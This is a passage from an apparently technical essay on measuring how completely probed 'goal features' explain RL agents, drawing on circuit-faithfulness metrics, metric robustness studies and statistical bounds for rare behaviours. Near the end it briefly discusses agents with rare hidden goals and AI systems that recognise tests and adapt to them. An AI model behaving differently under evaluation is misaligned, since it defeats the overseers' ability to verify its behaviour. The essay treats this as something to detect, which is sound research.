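*Searching for Goals* reports a case where edits based on probes failed. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers trained probes to predict which of several intermediate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were control probes that received only the agent's observation, because the situation usually makes it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

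The Heist probes would also need this control, because high accuracy in reading an agent's current goal means little if the goal is obvious from the screen.

The researchers then changed the network's weights instead. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

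The researchers suspect that these weights hold something closer to reflexes than to goals, such as a tendency to attack cows when cows are near. They found no common set of weights that they could redirect to any goal they chose. The copied weights had also just been trained for the new task, so the transplant's success shows how small a change can give this agent a new habit, but not what the agent was pursuing before the change.

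## Combining the tests into an estimate of completeness

A set of goal features can do well in one test and badly in another, so a researcher who has run several tests must decide how to combine the results. Researchers studying circuits in language models faced this problem earlier. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for a good circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

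### Three criteria for circuits

Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right name to the wrong one, and its average score was 3.56. They explained this ability with a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

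A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does, so that the difference between the model's average score, F(*M*), and the circuit's, F(*C*), is small. Here the difference was 0.46, and the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.

Faithfulness isn't enough if the model does the same job twice. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, that gives the right answer if either of them works. *C*₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only *C*₁ leaves out half of the mechanism. A complete circuit must therefore keep matching the model when both suffer the same damage. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

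|F(*C* without *K*) − F(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. If *K* is the whole of *C*₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has *C*₂ and works as before. The large difference reveals the missing half.

Minimality rules out unnecessary parts. For every component, there should be some set *K* of other components such that removing the component has an effect once *K* has been removed. Removing *K* first is necessary because some components can compensate for the loss of others. For example, if *C*₂ is a backup for *C*₁, removing part of *C*₁ from a circuit that contains both has no effect until *C*₂ is removed.

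The 26 heads passed the minimality test, although some of them changed the score by only about 1%. They also seemed complete when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when the team built *K* one component at a time to make the difference between the circuit's and the model's scores as large as possible, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. So removing certain components ruins the circuit but leaves the model mostly working, or the reverse.

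Nobody can test every *K* in a large circuit, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) avoids the search by removing the whole circuit and measuring how the rest of the model performs. The maze network's 11 cheese channels have only 2,048 subsets, so a researcher could test them all.

A completeness score, the share of the distance from floor to ceiling, is closer to what Wang and colleagues call "faithfulness" than to what they call "completeness".

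### The same criteria for goal features

To apply the criteria to the maze network, a researcher can remove the cheese's location from a channel by replacing the channel's activations with those from the same maze without cheese.

| Criterion | What it requires of the 11 cheese channels |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | If the other 117 channels lose the location, the mouse makes the same choices as before |
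| Completeness | If any of the 11 channels lose the location, it still makes no difference whether the other 117 keep it |
| Minimality | Each of the 11 channels affects the mouse's choices, at least once some of the others have lost the location |

Removing all the goal features at once is one case of the completeness test. If the mouse still goes to the cheese more often than it does when the cheese is hidden, other channels must be supplying the location. The three criteria don't cover prediction, because they all compare edited networks.

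### Three scores for one agent

Suppose a researcher has found some cheese channels in a hypothetical maze agent. In mazes where the agent has to choose between the cheese and the corner, it goes to the cheese 70% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" is right in 70% of them. Predictions based on the channels are right in 85%, and repeated runs show that no prediction could beat 95%.

For the steering test, the researcher removes the cheese from a second set of mazes and marks a square in the channels. The agent reaches that square in 10% of mazes without the mark, 50% with it, and 80% when real cheese is there.

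Finally, the researcher removes the information in the channels, and cheese-seeking falls from 70% to 40%. When the researcher hides the cheese from the agent, the agent reaches the cheese's square only 10% of the time.

| Test | Floor | Observed | Ceiling | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (correct) | 70% | 85% | 95% | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Steering (target reached) | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40 / 70 = 57% |
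| Removal (fall in cheese-seeking) | 0 points | 30 points | 60 points | 30 / 60 = 50% |

The scores look similar, but they fall short for different reasons. The channels may predict imperfectly because they lack information about the route to the corner. The mark may attract the agent less than real cheese because it is a crude imitation of the natural signal. The agent may still find some cheese after the removal because other channels also track it.

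The scores are also less precise than they look. If the 85% comes from 100 mazes, its 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Dividing this by the 25 points between floor and ceiling gives the prediction score a margin of 28 points, so it could be from 32% to 88%, even if the floor and ceiling are exactly right. With 1,000 mazes, the range shrinks to about 51% to 69%.

### Why an average would mislead

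The average of the three scores is 56%. Quite different features can produce the same average:

| Invented features | Prediction | Steering | Removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese channels above | 60% | 57% | 50% | 56% |
| One of two redundant copies | 78% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| A channel that only reports the decision | 95% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

In the second row, a strong edit to one copy steers the agent, but removing that copy has no effect because the other copy takes over. Readers cannot tell this from the average of 56%.

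Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers, the heads that normally output the right name. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Only four of the eight most important replacements had closely resembled Name Movers beforehand, so a search of the intact model for heads that looked like Name Movers would probably have missed some of them. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, likewise found that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to, so it steers features in both directions instead.

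The channel in the last row might feed only the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. It could then track the agent's decision almost perfectly, but editing it would never change a move. Real features can come close to this. A probe that predicted which box the Sokoban agent would move next had an F1 score of 0.74, but edits based on it produced the intended move in only 5.5% of cases on average.

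Taufeeque and colleagues require success in both tests instead of averaging the scores. They call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can read it from the activations and if editing the activations changes the plan accordingly. A feature that predicts the plan perfectly but has no control over it fails this definition, though an average would give it half the maximum score.

It also helps to run the tests on the same mazes and compare the results maze by maze. If the agent goes to the cheese in 70 of 100 mazes before an edit and 40 after it, it may have stopped going in 30 mazes, or stopped in 45 and started in 15 others. The removal score is 50% in both cases, but the second result would suggest that the edit disrupts the agent in ways the explanation doesn't predict.

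### When the method changes the score

The same test can give very different scores depending on how it is run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported. They varied which parts of the network they replaced, what they replaced them with, and whether they replaced them at every word. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

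The order of averaging also mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over all sentences and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a substantially higher result. The same can happen with mazes:

| Mazes | Floor | Observed | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese near the corner | 90% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| Cheese far from the corner | 50% | 60% | 90% | 25% |
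| Both groups, averaged first | 70% | 77% | 92.5% | 31% |

Averaging the two scores gives about 53% instead of 31%, because it counts the easy mazes equally even though there was hardly anything left to explain in them.

Some differences between methods matter because the methods test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose program they knew. One of its connections carries only the positions of letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the network. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

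This matters for the mouse's second goal, because a feature that pulled the mouse towards the top right equally strongly in every maze would have the same activations each time. Resampling would leave those activations unchanged, so a researcher who used only that method would conclude that the feature had no effect. Setting the activations to zero would remove the pull, though it might also disturb the network in other ways.

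Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of the same size. When they compared circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate experiment with circuits they had altered by hand, replacing signals with zeros instead of resampling them raised this error rate from 4.4% to 53.4% on one task, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

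Geng and colleagues argue that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes what the circuit receives. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared, which is good evidence for their explanation in those cases. But some of the other errors probably arose because they compared two different measures. The faithfulness score used all the model's output probabilities, while the check on new prompts mostly counted matching answers, so a circuit could reproduce the probabilities more closely and still get fewer answers right. The check also used only 100 prompts per task.

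*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of method and found that evidence about circuits did not hold across them. One remedy is to measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes and plot a curve, as Mueller and colleagues do, instead of publishing a single number. For the mouse, one could rank the channels in advance and score the top one, three, seven and 11. If seven channels score as well as 11, the other four add little. If the curve is still rising steeply at 11, the list is probably too short.

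### A goal in one state out of 1,000

Suppose an agent heads for the cheese in 999 of 1,000 states and pursues something else in the remaining one. The explanation "it heads for the cheese" then has an agreement of 99.9%. With a floor of 70% and a ceiling of 100%, the completeness score is 99.7%. Both figures would look reassuring even if the agent did something dangerous in the remaining state.

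A test might not include such a state at all. In 1,000 randomly chosen states, the chance of seeing none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More generally, if an agent departs from an explanation at rate *p*, the chance of no disagreement in *n* independent states is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 states show no disagreement, we can rule out disagreement rates above about 0.3%, three times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 states. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests and calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 tests with no harmful result. The 3/*n* approximation is rough for small samples. For 0 events in 20, it gives a bound of 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports 13.9%.

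The bound requires independent states. If the mouse takes 30 steps in each of 1,000 mazes, the researcher has 30,000 moves but not 30,000 independent tests, because the same goal usually drives every move in a maze. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) handles a similar problem cautiously: it combines 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs to make a million pairs, but treats these as only 1,000 independent samples when calculating its guarantees.

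The bound also holds only for the distribution the states came from. Testing an agent in three thousand mazes without keys can't show whether it pursues keys. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that Wang and colleagues' circuit often failed worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that these sentences activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their test sentences mentioned only eight different objects, so other objects may cause worse failures.

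For the same reason, decision squares need their own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the 3/*n* rule also applies to subgroups of patients. If only 60 of 3,000 test states are decision squares, the bound is 0.1% for all states but about 5% for decision squares, where the agent has a real choice.

An agent that moves partly at random will never match predictions perfectly. The invented agent above departs from even the best prediction in 5% of mazes, so in 1,000 mazes, one trip towards an unknown goal would be hard to pick out from about 50 random departures. Rerunning the mazes where the agent departed from the prediction helps, because most random departures won't recur, while one caused by a goal usually will.

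Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare goals. Kaur compares it with a test that has a 90% chance of revealing a problem if one exists and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. One clean result from this test is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from random prompts, when those prompts are used to distinguish a problem rate of 1 in 1,000 from an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000. A researcher who suspects that the agent seeks keys should therefore test it in mazes that contain keys.

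Researchers can use an explanation to choose inputs that test it. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by ignoring the one that appears twice, so they wrote sentences in which both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another mention of only the wrong name, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text didn't cause the errors.

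All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way during tests as elsewhere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that this assumption fails if a system can recognise a test and adapt to it. The maze mouse surely can't do that, but a language model might.

### A reporting protocol

Someone who wants to report how completely goal features explain an agent could proceed as follows:

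1. Choose the features and the strength of any edits on one set of mazes. Then fix them and run the tests on different mazes.
2. Score decision squares separately from forced moves.
3. Give the floor, the ceiling and the number of mazes for every score, and describe how the edits and averages work.
4. Repeat each test with random features that match the real ones in number and typical strength.
5. Collect the cases the explanation gets wrong and check them for a second goal.

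Geng and colleagues apply the first step strictly, using one set of prompts to score circuits, another to check them, and a third to calculate the average activations used as replacements.

A completeness score needs a suitable ceiling, which is easy to overlook. Taufeeque and colleagues measured a drop in solve rate for the Sokoban agent's path channels, but turning that drop into a completeness score would also require knowing how far the rate falls when all 96 channels lose their memory.

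It would be reasonable to use 99 random sets of features as controls. If the real features beat all of them, the chance of a random set doing equally well is about 1 in 100. Control results from one network may not hold for another. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested random edits in six language models and found almost no effect in five, but erratic changes in the sixth.

The last step takes the most judgement. For the invented agent, the prediction is wrong in 15 mazes out of 100, and the best possible prediction would be wrong in about five. The researcher could rerun the 15 mazes, set aside those where the agent usually does what was predicted, and look at where it goes in the rest. If it often ends up beside a blue door, the researcher should test the agent in new mazes with and without blue doors. The original 15 can only suggest that the agent has a goal involving blue doors, because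 a close look at any 15 mazes will turn up some coincidence.

No published study of an agent appears to follow all five steps. Arghal and colleagues probably come closest in their study of a language model that navigates a grid. They combined evidence from behaviour, decoded maps and edits, and looked for a second goal in the model's mistakes. They found that 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the useless key, but this figure also needs to be compared with a chance baseline, because a random step would bring the model closer to the key roughly half the time.

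The team also didn't connect the key to the model's activations. Their map probe had no category for keys, so the decoded maps couldn't show the object that was drawing the model off its route.
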